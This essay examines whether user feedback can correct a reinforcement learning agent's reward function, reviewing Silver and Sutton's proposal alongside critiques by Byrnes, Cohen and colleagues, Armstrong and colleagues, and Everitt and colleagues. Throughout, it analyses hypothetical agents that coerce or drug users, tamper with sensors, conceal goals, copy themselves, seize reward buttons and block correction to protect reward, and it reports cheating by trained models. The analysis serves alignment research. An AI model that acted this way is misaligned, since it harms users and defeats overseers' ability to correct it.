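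Both versions of the paperclip example also rely on feedback from people other than the user. A customer who ordered paperclips may be delighted to receive so many, while the builders and neighbours object. The chapter's description of the loop mentions only feedback from users, although its paperclip example refers more broadly to human concern. A developer would need to give outsiders a way to complain and decide how much their complaints should count against the customer's satisfaction.

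### Goals that people set for each other

Silver and Sutton compare the feedback loop to the way people set goals for one another and change them when they see others gaming the system, neglecting long-term well-being or causing unwanted harm. A sales manager might pay her staff a bonus for every contract they sign. When they start signing up customers who cancel within a month, she pays only for contracts that last a year. When they then neglect existing customers, she adds a bonus for renewals. Her scheme was never quite right and perhaps never will be, but the firm can still do well.

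This is a good reason not to demand a perfect reward function before building anything, since people manage without perfect goals in most of what they do together. It is weaker evidence that the loop would work with a very capable agent. The bonus isn't the only thing that restrains the sales staff. Most wouldn't rob a customer even if they could get away with it, and none can outwit everyone else in the firm. An agent that learns only from reward would have such scruples only if its training somehow produced them. The chapter concedes that the loop, like human goal-setting, doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, but it doesn't discuss these differences between an agent and an employee.

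### Measured results as a check on opinion

Silver and Sutton object to having people judge an agent's actions before seeing their consequences. Their objection is mainly about capability, but it also applies to safety, because raters can approve a bad strategy that looks good to them.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton give an example from the history of ideas. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. Without such tests, they warn, an agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." Similarly, doctors who believed in bloodletting would have given high marks to an agent that recommended it, while a record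 of which patients recovered could have provided evidence against the treatment.

User feedback can correct mistakes that measurements don't reveal. A heart-rate monitor can show that an exercise plan isn't working, but not that the user would rather have her evenings free. A system that uses both measurements and feedback can discover when its advice fails and when it is pursuing the wrong result.

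The drawback is that nobody can measure a consequence before it happens. An expert who reads a treatment plan in advance can reject it, whereas a blood test reveals the harm only after the patient has taken the drug. A developer could still let an expert veto dangerous plans. But the expert would probably also veto some good plans that he didn't understand, which would restore part of the limit on the agent's performance that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

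### The risks they concede

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act on their own for long periods will, by default, give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and therefore require "a high bar of trust and responsibility." They also acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make agents harder to interpret. If people can't follow an agent's reasoning, they may not discover a bad plan until they see its results, which makes their feedback more important. If they also have fewer chances to step in, they may give that feedback too late.

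Long-term goals create another difficulty, because a step that does harm at first may still contribute to success later. A user who is exhausted in the second week of a fitness plan may be on a bad plan, or on a good plan that is hard at the start. If the system changes the reward function after every complaint, the agent may never finish anything difficult, but if it waits to see how the plan turns out, it loses the early correction that was supposed to make it safe. The chapter gives no rule for telling the two kinds of plan apart.

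They also suggest that the time needed for physical experiments, such as drug trials, may slow AI's self-improvement. This might give people more time to react.

### Sutton's doubts about control

Sutton has argued that people shouldn't always try to control what AI systems want. Whether the loop works is a separate question, but this view affects how much correction he would consider enough. At a 2023 conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and asked who should have the authority to define them. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said alignment between people and AI doesn't need to be perfect, and that it might sometimes be appropriate to treat AI systems as citizens instead of tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which would presumably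 also cover a fitness coach.

In 2025 Sutton presented ideas from the chapter at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Edmonton. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces the talk. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he counted proposals to align AI with people's goals, pause AI or limit its computing power as calls for centralised control. He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals and all benefit.

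This seems to conflict with a chapter that looks for a reliable way to steer an agent towards whatever its user wants. The two could be compatible if each user adjusted her own agent and no central authority set goals for everyone. But in a lecture in Singapore that June, Sutton said that instead of changing the AI, "we ought to change the world in which they live." NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) explains that he wants a world in which AI finds cooperation natural. The loop would instead change the agent's own goals. Sutton also sees less danger than many of his colleagues do. In September he told a Shanghai conference that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

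In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general agent would be. Sutton called it "arbitrary", since a chess player's reward is winning and a squirrel's may have to do with getting nuts. He would add a reward for understanding the environment better. He didn't mention users adjusting the reward.

Later in the interview, Sutton argued that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps:

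1. Humanity has no government or organisation that gives it a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He added that the outcome could be good or bad and encouraged people to think positively about it. But the fourth step could undermine the loop, because if agents gain power over the people who rate them, those people may no longer be able to change the agents' rewards.

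Patel suggested that people could treat AI somewhat like their children, whose lives they don't plan in detail but to whom they try to teach robust and prosocial values. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he argued that people can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary. He also said that people should try to make the future good but recognise the limits of their control, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way.

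Silver appears more worried about losing control. Byrnes quotes him as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who shares that concern would probably need stronger evidence that correction works than someone who thinks alignment can be loose.

### What the case depends on

The claim that people can often correct a misaligned reward depends on four premises, which Silver and Sutton don't state or defend individually.

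1. **Harm shows up in the feedback.** The fitness coach's user noticed that she was sleeping badly, but she enjoyed the effects of the sedative. Feedback can also miss harm that takes years to appear or that falls on people whom nobody asks. Watching for signs of distress, as Silver suggests, would reveal more than a weekly rating, but it wouldn't help with harm that people find pleasant.

2. **The feedback comes before irreversible harm.** In Fry's example, a user whose heart has stopped can't report that she is dissatisfied. She would have to feel faint and complain while her heart rate was still falling, and the agent would have to change course in time. The paperclip example is similar, since it assumes that production grows slowly enough for people to become concerned while they can still do something about it.

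3. **The system can reach a reward function that is good enough.** It doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to lead the agent to behave acceptably. The fitness coach couldn't recover from recommending the sedative because it had no information about medication. Byrnes rejects this premise for powerful agents. Even if a good one exists, repeated corrections won't necessarily lead to it.

4. **The agent doesn't work against the update.** It must not hide its mistakes, pressure people into silence or stop anyone from changing its reward.

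The fourth premise becomes harder to take for granted as agents get better at planning. Silver and Sutton want an agent's world model to predict its future conversations with the user, so a good enough model could predict her complaints. Suppose the factory agent earns one point per paperclip and makes 100 a day, but that after 30 days, complaints will lead to a new reward function under which it makes only 10 a day. The year is then worth 6,350 points by the original reward function, instead of 36,500. If the agent judges its plans by that original function, preventing the complaints is worth about 30,000 points.

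An agent might instead judge its plans by the reward it will actually receive. If the new function gives 10 points per paperclip for the first 10 each day, the agent will still earn 100 points a day, so it has nothing to gain by preventing the complaints. But it has a reason to prevent them if the new function gives fewer points. Silver and Sutton don't specify how their agent would value a future in which its reward function has changed.

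A fitness coach with modest abilities could plausibly satisfy all four premises most of the time. Its mistakes are usually small, and its user notices many of them and can switch it off. The paperclip maker is a much harder case, because an agent able to use up the Earth's resources could probably also foresee that people would object and try to stop it.

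## The case that no reward function in the loop is safe

Steven Byrnes agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's chapter. Like them, he expects powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning agents that resemble DeepMind's 2019 game-playing program MuZero more than today's chatbots. But he says no one knows how to make such an agent care about people. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, published the same month as the chapter, he argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an agent that cooperates with its users while doing so benefits it and betrays them once it no longer does.

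Byrnes sets a low bar for success. He puts aside cases in which people are confused about what they want, and asks only whether an agent would murder its programmers and users if it got a good opportunity. He thinks even that problem is unsolved, and says he has no good plan for solving it. He adds that alignment researchers understood nearly all of his objections fifteen years ago, and cites Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Nobody has built such an agent, so he argues by reasoning about how one would learn.

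### Ways to game each signal

Byrnes starts with the measurements that Silver and Sutton suggest for a user who wants to get fitter, such as her heart rate, sleep duration and step count. He argues that a capable agent could raise her heart rate and step count by threatening to kill her unless she exercised, and could stop her from turning it off. It could also strap her tracker to a paint shaker, or drug her to make her sleep longer. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money around the world in case it proved useful, and threaten whoever marks the final exam.

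In a footnote, Silver and Sutton treat human feedback as the agent's overall objective. Byrnes objects, as he does to Silver's podcast remarks, that an agent could force people to give happier signals. He invites Silver and Sutton to write the code for a reward function that would make an agent support human well-being, and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that human feedback would fix these examples, because an agent in training would be too weak to force anyone to praise it. Its first attempts at coercion would earn bad ratings, so it would learn to avoid coercion. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad, but still discovers when to sacrifice it. He expects a powerful agent to explore widely enough to discover when coercion works, too.

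The comparison slightly favors his side. AlphaZero can lose its queen in millions of practice games, whereas an agent that threatens its only user probably won't get many more chances. It would have to predict that a threat would now succeed, which a good enough world model might let it do.

### Choosing among dangerous reward functions

Byrnes expected Silver and Sutton to object that their bilevel design is more sophisticated than a fixed list of signals. He finds their description vague, so he reconstructs it as a reward function that contains a second, smaller learning system. When users press a "good" or "bad" button, the smaller system adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as a user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of likes on Facebook. He is very uncertain whether this is what they meant, and he isn't sure that it would work at all.

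Every set of 100 weights is a different reward function, so the system searches a 100-dimensional space. Byrnes calls this space a "snake pit" because he thinks every reward function in it would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. In the earlier notation, feedback selects $\phi$ and the agent learns the policy $\theta^*(\phi)$. If $\theta^*(\phi)$ is dangerous for every available $\phi$, then selecting $\phi$ more carefully cannot make the agent safe.

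The fitness coach with three signals shows how this could happen. If the coach became able to lock its user in a gym, make her exercise and drug her at night, doing so would score 10 for steps, 10 for sleep and 9 for heart rate.

| Behaviour | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound coaching | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Overtraining | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Shaking the tracker | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Sedation | 3 | 10 | 6 |
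| Imprisonment | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Imprisonment matches or beats every other behaviour on every signal, so it earns the most reward under any set of positive weights. A negative weight would only reward the coach for making that signal worse. Unlike the user who enjoyed the sedative, the imprisoned user hates what is happening and may be able to complain, but no set of positive weights would make the coach release her.

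The result depends on what the coach can do as well as on its reward function. A coach that can only send messages cannot imprison her, and some reward functions would lead it to coach well. The claim that every option is bad is therefore false for weak agents. This is consistent with Byrnes's view, since he expects this kind of training to produce impressive and profitable systems for quite a while.

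He also accepts that a short-term goal, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, might remove much of the agent's motive for seizing power, but he objects that it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton promote. Bounded tasks should help for a similar reason. An agent asked to plan one Spanish lesson would gain less from stealing money than one with five years to get its pupil through an exam. The argument applies to agents that plan well over long periods and can act on the world in many ways, which is the kind of agent Silver and Sutton hope to build.

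### A reward network that understands language

Byrnes's reconstruction may be unfair to Silver and Sutton in one respect. He imagines a weighted list of measurements, while they propose a neural network that also takes in the agent's conversations with its user. Such a network could learn that "let me out" is a bad sign and give imprisonment a low reward despite the excellent readings, which no set of weights on steps, sleep and heart rate can do.

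Byrnes says in a note that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function may change how an agent games it but won't stop the gaming. He gives his reasons in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), where an imagined opponent suggests training a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and using it as the reward function. This resembles RLHF, which works tolerably well for chatbots.

Byrnes replies that RLHF works because it changes the model only gently, often with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If developers train a language model hard against the same reward model, it finds strange outputs that score well. The opponent points out that these are harmless, since the model only prints the word "bean" over and over. Byrnes thinks they are harmless only because current reinforcement learning is poor at producing competent behaviour. An agent that learns nearly everything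 from reward needs strong training to do anything useful, and if that training succeeds, the agent will competently pursue strange outcomes that score well.

He also argues that a classifier can penalise only what it detects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds much better, but in practice they are the same penalty. Suppose a successful lie earns the agent $g$ points, and getting caught costs it $c$ points. If the chance of getting caught is $q$, a lie is worth $g-qc$ on average, so lying pays whenever

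$$q<\frac{g}{c}$$

If a lie earns 1 point and detection subtracts 10, lying raises the expected score when the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 1%, but it also makes skill at hiding lies more valuable. Similarly, a network that reacts to "let me out" gives the coach a reason to free its user or to take away her phone.

These are good reasons to distrust a reward network that reads language, but they don't prove that every such network is dangerous. Byrnes himself thinks there is probably a reward function that would make an agent both highly capable and compassionate, but he claims that nobody has one they have strong reason to trust. The snake pit argument is convincing when the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurements and the agent can manipulate them all, but for neural networks in general it is closer to a prediction.

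### Debugging until the agent can plan around it

Developers already correct reward functions by trial and error. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically design them in this ad hoc way because the true measure of success often gives an agent too little to learn from. Byrnes describes a version he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn the agent off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again.

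Byrnes's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent scored points by driving in circles while on fire. A developer could reward the agent for passing waypoints along the course, or remove the targets it was circling to hit. He thinks making fixes like these is a great way to work today and will remain so for some time.

He expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' next correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects developers to change its goals could prepare by hiding those goals, gathering resources and copying itself to a computer they don't control. The factory agent in the earlier paperclip example had a motive to do this.

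If Byrnes is right, years of successful corrections would provide little reassurance about a much more capable agent. He also suspects that developers would miss the warning signs. An agent might first try to conceal its behaviour and fail. The developers would then train it until they saw no more attempts, consider the problem solved and go back to making money, even if the agent had only become better at concealment. Experiments could help show whether repeated repairs remove a fault or just its visible symptoms.

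This argument is weakest on timing. Byrnes expects systems to turn from useful to existentially dangerous "rather sharply" as their capabilities grow. If the change were gradual, developers would see many failed attempts to evade correction and have time to respond. A commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver would make this point, treating alignment as a normal engineering problem that people can work through before agents can do irreversible damage. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one. His reply is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle how much warning developers would get.

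Byrnes is more optimistic than many alignment researchers about goal misgeneralization. In the agents he describes, a learned value function estimates how good a plan is in advance, and the reward arrives only after the agent has carried it out. The estimate and the reward can differ for a new kind of plan. But if the agent keeps learning, each mistake brings a reward that corrects the value function, and Byrnes thinks this normally solves the problem. In *Foom & Doom 2* he makes two exceptions. An agent may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, before any correction arrives. It may also deliberately avoid the experience that would correct it, much as people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to start wanting them. The Spanish tutor that kept its learners away from Madrid was close to the second case, although it wasn't doing so to protect its goals.

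### Why kind chatbots may be poor evidence

Most chatbots behave helpfully most of the time, and few people suspect them of waiting for a chance to kill their users. Byrnes agrees that this good behaviour is evidence about current language models, but he doesn't think it tells us much about agents that learn from experience.

A language model first learns to continue human text. Training on text in which people answer a question kindly makes the model more likely to answer kindly itself. Byrnes contrasts this with an agent that watches a man queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already wants some. Most people would also feel some pull to do as others do, because humans have innate social drives that such an agent would lack by default.

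*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the difference with partly invented numbers for the chance that a language model writes a correct proof of a difficult result:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After learning to continue human text | 0.1% |
| After RLHF | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this example. Byrnes concludes that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people and pick up human habits in the process. He adds that people should worry more about language models if reinforcement learning comes to account for a larger share.

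He defends his view of future systems again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). Unless someone invents new techniques, he expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, without caring whether anyone lives or dies. A commenter on the post pointed out that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of language-model training. Optimists could argue that a system that starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it gets better at achieving them.

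Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that if agents like MuZero make a comeback, he expects developers to build them with language models as components. He also expects many safety techniques to work for both language models and these agents, including RLHF, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and precautions that limit the harm a misaligned model can do.

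This part of Byrnes's case therefore depends on how developers build the agent. It applies most directly to a system that learns without any imitation, which two of Silver's investors say his company plans to build. It is weaker against an agent that starts as a language model and then learns from experience. AlphaProof, the chapter's main example, falls in between. It started from human proofs, but mathematical proofs contain little about how to treat people.

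### Whether progress requires solving reward hacking

Another reply to Byrnes is that the agent he describes may never become capable enough to be dangerous. A commenter on the original post pointed to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two 2025 language models that were trained heavily with reinforcement learning and often cheated on tasks. If a company sets a million AI researchers to work on improving AI, and they keep writing impressive papers whose methods don't work, progress will stall until someone finds a lasting solution to reward hacking. That solution might also help with alignment.

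Byrnes thinks companies can avoid this without solving alignment. They could give a person a reward button and tell her to press it only when she is sure the work succeeded. An agent asked to make a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had been in her bank account for a while. She wouldn't need to understand how it earned the money, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Such rewards would be rare, but he expects any truly capable agent to be able to learn from them.

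The commenter objected that keeping a person in the process would waste most of the benefit of automation, and that agents couldn't become much better than human experts if human experts had to grade them. The umbrella example partly answers this objection, because people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. That answer works less well for a research paper whose mistakes may take years to find. Byrnes agrees that the button would be a bad way to train an agent to do alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and alignment researchers already convince one another of incompatible things.

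Byrnes compared using the button to controlling someone with an addictive drug that only one person can make. The button works until the agent can seize it. Keeping it in a guarded bunker might delay that, and the company would earn more money in the meantime. The commenter replied that if an agent could seize the button for a whole year and didn't, that would be good reason for optimism. Byrnes agreed, but his scenario was about an agent that had not yet had the chance.

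A person who waits for the result before pressing a button gives what Silver and Sutton call grounded human feedback. Byrnes accepts that such feedback could train very useful agents, but he doubts that it would keep restraining them once they could control the feedback themselves.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes looks for a kind of reward function that might avoid this problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly a person's general abilities.) He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, and non-behaviorist if it also depends on what the agent is thinking. He believes every behaviorist reward function would eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme against people.

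Silver and Sutton's network takes in the agent's interactions with its user and its environment, so it appears to be behaviorist. Byrnes therefore has a better argument against it than the one based on the 100 weights, because even a network that understands language perfectly could reward the agent for a bad act that left no trace in those interactions.

He illustrates the difference with a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea to give his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would never meet the aliens, and nobody would find out. He would refuse, he thinks because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant to him. An agent with a behaviorist reward has no such reaction. When it breaks a small rule unnoticed, it gets the benefit without a penalty, so it learns to break bigger ones.

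Byrnes tentatively explains why people don't gradually learn to ignore suffering they can't see. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people while they are present and stops updating that knowledge when they are absent, so someone who gets away with harming an absent friend doesn't thereby unlearn compassion. Byrnes presents this as a simplified hypothesis about the brain and has not turned it into a reward function for a machine. To use the idea, developers would need a reliable way to read an agent's thoughts, and training could teach the agent to think in ways that their method missed. Rewarding thoughts also isn't enough by itself. Byrnes counts curiosity as a non-behaviorist reward and thinks it makes misalignment worse.

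The same post describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep adjusting an agent, and Byrnes offers no solution. Continued learning from a flawed reward function makes the agent's desires match the flaws more and more closely, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. If developers stopped this learning early, or only in certain situations, the agent's desires would depend on what it happened to learn first, and it would have to apply old concepts to a changed world. For example, an agent that had learned to want "human flourishing" might extend the phrase to some future technology in a way that would horrify people.

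An agent might also stop the updates itself. Byrnes imagines a man halfway through a project to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes expects agents to protect their goals for the same reason, though he calls this a very strong default rather than a certainty, since people often welcome some changes in what they want. For Silver and Sutton's loop, this means feedback might change the reward function without changing what the agent wants.

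A commenter on that post questioned how much morality comes from innate social drives. People owned slaves for most of history, often seeing their suffering every day, and later generations learned to condemn slavery through argument and culture. The commenter thought that an AI could learn values similarly, and that Claude Opus already uses moral intuitions from its training to reason about unfamiliar cases. If so, an agent may not need a reward function modelled on the human brain. But it seems the agent would have to learn from human culture what to value as well as what people believe, which brings the argument back to imitation.

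Byrnes has become more specific about the difficulties of his own approach. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he discusses three ways copying these instincts might fail. The agent might care about the wrong beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. Or the agent's desire for particular outcomes might eventually overwhelm its desire to behave well.

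He wants many more people to work on the problem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and that nearly all the rest is about how to maximise it. He calls Silver and Sutton's proposal "fundamentally doomed" but gives them credit for making one, since most researchers in the field don't.

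### Taking control of the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer sends it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by putting a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it no longer needs to improve the world to get a high reward.

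In Silver and Sutton's loop, the box corresponds to the user's satisfaction and the camera to whatever records it. More feedback would not resolve the ambiguity, because every rating reaches the agent through the same channel.

An agent that controlled its reward would also have a reason to keep people from taking that control away. Suppose it earns one point a day until someone stops it. If the chance of being stopped is 1% a day, it can expect about 100 points in total, and reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the expected total to about 1,000. The agent could nearly always take some further precaution, so if it plans far ahead, it could keep finding uses for more energy and resources, including those that people need.

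The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain and understands what it could gain by learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
- Testing the two explanations costs it little.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to control its reward, unless some theoretical argument rules this out.
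- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably defeat people who tried to stop it.

Byrnes's account of learning gives one reason to doubt the third assumption, which is especially open to dispute. He expects an agent to value the noticeable things that usually come just before its reward, rather than the reward signal itself. If a person rewards the agent by pressing a red button, it will probably want the button pressed and will seize the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire inside, even if it knows exactly how the wiring works. People can likewise understand what cocaine does without wanting any. The agent might become addicted if it short-circuited the wire once, but it may see no reason to try.

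An agent like this might never hold the paper up to the camera, but that wouldn't help its user much if it took her button instead. She would be safe only if it had come to value something she also values, such as her health, more than the button. Byrnes accepts that errors in what an agent learns could in theory cancel errors in its reward function, but he thinks this is unlikely and sees nothing in Silver and Sutton's proposal that would bring it about.

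## Designs that treat feedback as evidence about the goal

The factory agent in the paperclip example could protect about 30,000 points by preventing complaints, because complaints would change its reward function. Some researchers share Byrnes's worry about such agents but think a designer can remove this motive by changing how the agent uses feedback. In most of their designs, the agent treats feedback as evidence about a goal it cannot change.

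### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their reward function should be while maximising it, as Silver and Sutton's agents would. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which career counts as success. Banking is the easier goal, so success is worth 10 points there and 1 point in medicine.

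Suppose the child knows that her mother would say banking and her father would say medicine. If she only wants points, she asks her mother. She learns nothing new from the answer, and she has in effect chosen her own goal by choosing whom to ask.

A fitness coach could do much the same by choosing when to ask. Its user might say she mostly wants to feel relaxed if it asks just after a massage, which is easy to arrange, but she might say she wants to run faster if it asks after she loses a race, which is hard. A coach that gets more reward from the easy goal would wait until after a massage to ask.

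Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it should expect to end up with. For a policy $\pi$, that expected reward function is

$$\bar R_\pi=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

Here $P(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the policy produces the history $h$, and $P(R\mid h)$ is the probability that the learning process settles on reward function $R$ after that history. The process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average, at the start and from every later point. The child's process is riggable because asking her mother gives the banking reward and asking her father gives the medical one.

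If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the average would be half banking and half medicine whichever parent she asked, so her process would be unriggable. But her parents would sometimes disagree, and then her choice of parent would still decide her career, even though she couldn't tell beforehand which career it would lead to.

A stricter condition excludes this. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't change:

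$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Each $\mu$ is one way the world might be. Experience can change the agent's opinion about which world it is in, but it can't change which reward function is right in that world. The child's process meets this condition if her parents always agree, since either answer then shows her what both of them think.

A chess example shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with those pieces. Before the toss, it can choose to swap its goal, so that it plays one side but should want the other to win. The process is unriggable because white and black remain equally likely to be the side it should want to win. The agent should still choose the swap, because losing its own game on purpose is much easier than winning.

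Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. The counterpart can have very odd reward functions, though. In the example of the child with two independent parents, when both parents favour banking, one counterpart gives her one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward.

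They also prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a plan that is certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn. With any riggable process, the agent would pick such a plan under some reassignment of the reward functions. For example, suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because she would then get 9 points (10 minus 1), compared with 1 point after asking her father. Yet by either the banking reward alone or the medical reward alone, she would have done better to ask her father.

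### Feedback the agent never touched

Their remedy is to have the agent aim for what people would have said if it had not interfered. Suppose developers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the function itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging one, because a forgery is not evidence of what that person would have written.

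Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a twelve-square grid, with money for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say. They compared an ordinary learner, which adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, with a counterfactual learner, which aimed for what the mother would have said if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner |
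|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for a loop that relies on feedback. The learner could predict the answer, but as long as it didn't ask, it could keep treating the two goals as equally likely. A coach built this way might avoid asking its user about her sleep because it can already predict her answer.

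Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Doing so would limit users' ability to change the reward function as they go along, which is the main appeal of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

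### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study more broadly how agents interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, either by editing its code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the information the function receives. A fitness-coaching agent does this when it gets its user to clip her tracker to a dog, because the readings no longer measure her steps. Sending her on midnight walks isn't tampering, because the tracker still counts her steps correctly. The fault there is in which behavior the function rewards, and the proposed remedies don't address it.

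In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards the agent for rocks. She corrects the function if the agent passes her. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

| How the agent judges a plan | What the best agent of this kind does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both objects worth +1 and collects both |
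| By its current reward function, expecting later changes to alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and gathers diamonds once she has corrected it |
| By what the user really wants, which it has to find out | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

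The first agent adds up $r_{\phi_t}(s_t)$, the reward in each future situation under whatever reward function is then in force. The next two add up $r_{\phi_k}(s_t)$, where $\phi_k$ is the reward function at time $k$, when they make the plan. Using the current reward function removes the incentive to install an easier one. But an agent that foresees how a correction will change its own behaviour still has a reason to prevent the correction.

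If the factory agent plans as though its reward function will never change, it expects to make just as many paperclips whether or not people complain, so it would gain nothing by silencing the builders. When the correction comes, it starts following the new reward function.

This is probably the easiest remedy, and some agents may have it already. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best choices will follow it, may naturally ignore such changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the choices the agent actually makes next, may take them into account.

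The drawback is that the agent lacks foresight. It may spend a month stacking rocks that it then has to clear away. A coaching agent might book a year of races for a user who is obviously losing interest in running. Such an agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The remedy removes only the motive that comes from the reward update. If the builders' complaints could also lead a court to close the factory, the agent would again have a reason to silence them, because closure would mean fewer paperclips.

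The last agent in the table has more foresight, because it can plan for several goals its user might have. But its designer has to specify how feedback relates to the goal, because the agent never observes the goal directly and so can't learn this from its own data. When a user on sedatives gives her coach a 9, the coach needs to know that the rating reflects how rested she feels and is weak evidence about her health. If the designer gets this relationship wrong, the agent may treat a sound correction as uninformative. It may also seek information too aggressively. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what she prefers. The necessary calculations can also take a lot of computing power.

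One proposal is to combine the two approaches, so that an agent learns about a fixed goal but ignores possible changes to its learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace that process without the agent resisting.

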